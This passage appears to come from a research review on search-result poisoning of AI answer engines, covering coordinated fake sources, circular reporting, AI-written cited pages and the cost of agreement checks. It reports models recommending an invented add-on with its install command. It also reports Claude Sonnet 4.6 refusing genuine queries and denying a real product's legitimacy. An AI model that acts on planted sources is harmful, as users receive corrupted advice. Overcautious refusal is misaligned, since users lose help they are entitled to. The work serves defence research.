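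The table doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the first row had one fake result out of ten and the other two rows had three. Chen and colleagues therefore varied the number of fake results separately, using only Gemini 3 Flash. When the sources were distinct and agreed with each other, success rose from 39% with one to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or moving the fake results up or down the list made almost no difference.

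Metales and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3.2, which accepted 71% of false claims when three copies came from different outlets and none when all three came from the same outlet. But phi4 also responded to repetition from a single outlet, as did the models that Schuster and colleagues tested with duplicated tables. Still, more models seem to be swayed when the copies are attributed to different sources.

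The third row of the table is the most worrying. Most of the models were at least as likely to believe sources that cited one another as sources that seemed to agree independently, even though the citations showed that the sources were not independent. Two of the three Gemini models were slightly less likely to believe the sources that cited one another.

Prompting models to scrutinize and compare their sources helped, but not enough. The rate at which they were fooled fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Searching more didn't guarantee a lower rate either. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches per question and was fooled 9.1% of the time, while GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.4 and was fooled 0.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected signs of coordination in some results and answered from the others.

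These rates don't show how often ordinary users get corrupted recommendations, because the experiment guaranteed that the fake material would appear in the search results. They do show that asking a model to look for agreement can't replace tracing where the agreement came from. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend building checks for independence into the search system, with instructions to the model as a supplement. (The same concern applies to Google's consensus check for snippets.)

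### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, sources that seem to confirm a claim actually got it from each other. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, Google's snippet about King Obama eventually cited an article that had reported the snippet as a mistake. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give older examples of false stories that spread across several sources in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

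*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) points out that one operator can also deliberately publish a false claim on one website and cite it from another. An audit of citations would find nothing wrong.

Chu and colleagues measured how often search results include pages written to attract AI systems. Their detector flagged 8.9% of the 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini retrieved for 1,000 real queries, and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. About 69% of the citations on the flagged pages led to sources that were hard for readers to check or had little editorial oversight.

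The 8.9% figure is uncertain because nobody knows for sure which owners had optimized their pages. If the detector wrongly flagged even 5% of ordinary pages, false alarms would account for about half of that figure. An optimized page may also be accurate, but a system that counts a page's citations as evidence would give credit for something that page owners now have a commercial reason to add.

AI-written pages raise a similar problem. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos of Northwestern University asked four answer engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers could read 19,154 of the cited pages, and detection software flagged 3,056 of these (16%) as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

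The true share may be higher. The software made no mistakes on 400 test passages, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages that were cited, and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%. Readers could rarely have known which pages were AI-written, since none of the 200 flagged pages that the researchers checked disclosed it.

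Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether AI-written pages were accurate, but even accurate pages may not be independent sources. An AI-written page may reword an article that the answer engine has already found, which text matching would miss. Two pages could also repeat the same error because the same model wrote both, even if neither copied the other. An answer engine that cites such a page may be counting another AI's answer as independent confirmation.

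### The costs of requiring agreement

Checking several sources takes time. On the bookstore data, a simple vote took 0.2 seconds, copy detection took 28 seconds and the full method took more than three minutes. Those times are for 1,263 books on a 2009 computer, so one question on modern hardware would take far less. But a system like MADAM-RAG, which reads each page separately, would need 33 responses from the model instead of one for ten pages and three rounds of discussion. Most people would probably accept that delay for a question about a child's medicine, but not for a football score.

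Requiring a second source also blocks true claims that have only one. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which half of the true claims had a single source, and each false claim had one source and ten copies of it. A rule that required two separate groups of reports accepted half of the true claims. It also accepted 57% of the false ones, because in those cases the copy detector missed at least one of the ten copies and counted it as a new source. When 80% of the true claims had a single source, the rule accepted 22% of the true claims.

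A simpler rule, which required any three reports, was even worse. It accepted every false claim that the copies had spread and only a quarter of the true claims. Telling readers that a claim has only one source, instead of rejecting it, would avoid losing true claims.

Even independent sources can outvote a correct minority. Suppose three independent news sites, each right 70% of the time, contradict one specialist who is right 90% of the time. The majority is more likely to be right, but an answer that gave only its view would still be wrong about 41% of the time, which is a reason to report the disagreement.

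Honest sellers can also lose out when evidence for their claims is missing. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, tested a system that lowers a product's ranking if its description makes claims that a separate file of evidence doesn't support. With perfect labels for which claims had support, the share of unsupported descriptions in the top three fell from 65% to 43%, and no honest product lost its place. But when they removed some of the evidence from the file, wrongful demotions rose by 31 percentage points, even though the products and their descriptions hadn't changed. A small company with few reviews could be wrongly demoted in the same way, even if its website is truthful.

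Real systems wouldn't have perfect labels either. Xia and colleagues found that none of the automatic judges they tested met their standard for reliability. Checking for suspicious writing can't replace outside evidence, because an honest description and an invented one can use exactly the same words. Li and colleagues warn that filters that remove too many good pages can damage answers as much as manipulation does. Their own defence kept 94% of the legitimate use of sources, so it still lost some useful evidence.

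Chen and colleagues found that the most resistant model in their experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also reject genuine information. They asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, in ten situations where a bad choice could be costly. Although the search results were genuine, Claude gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten appropriately. When the researchers then inserted three fake sources that agreed on an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4 mini always recommended it and supplied the command to install it.
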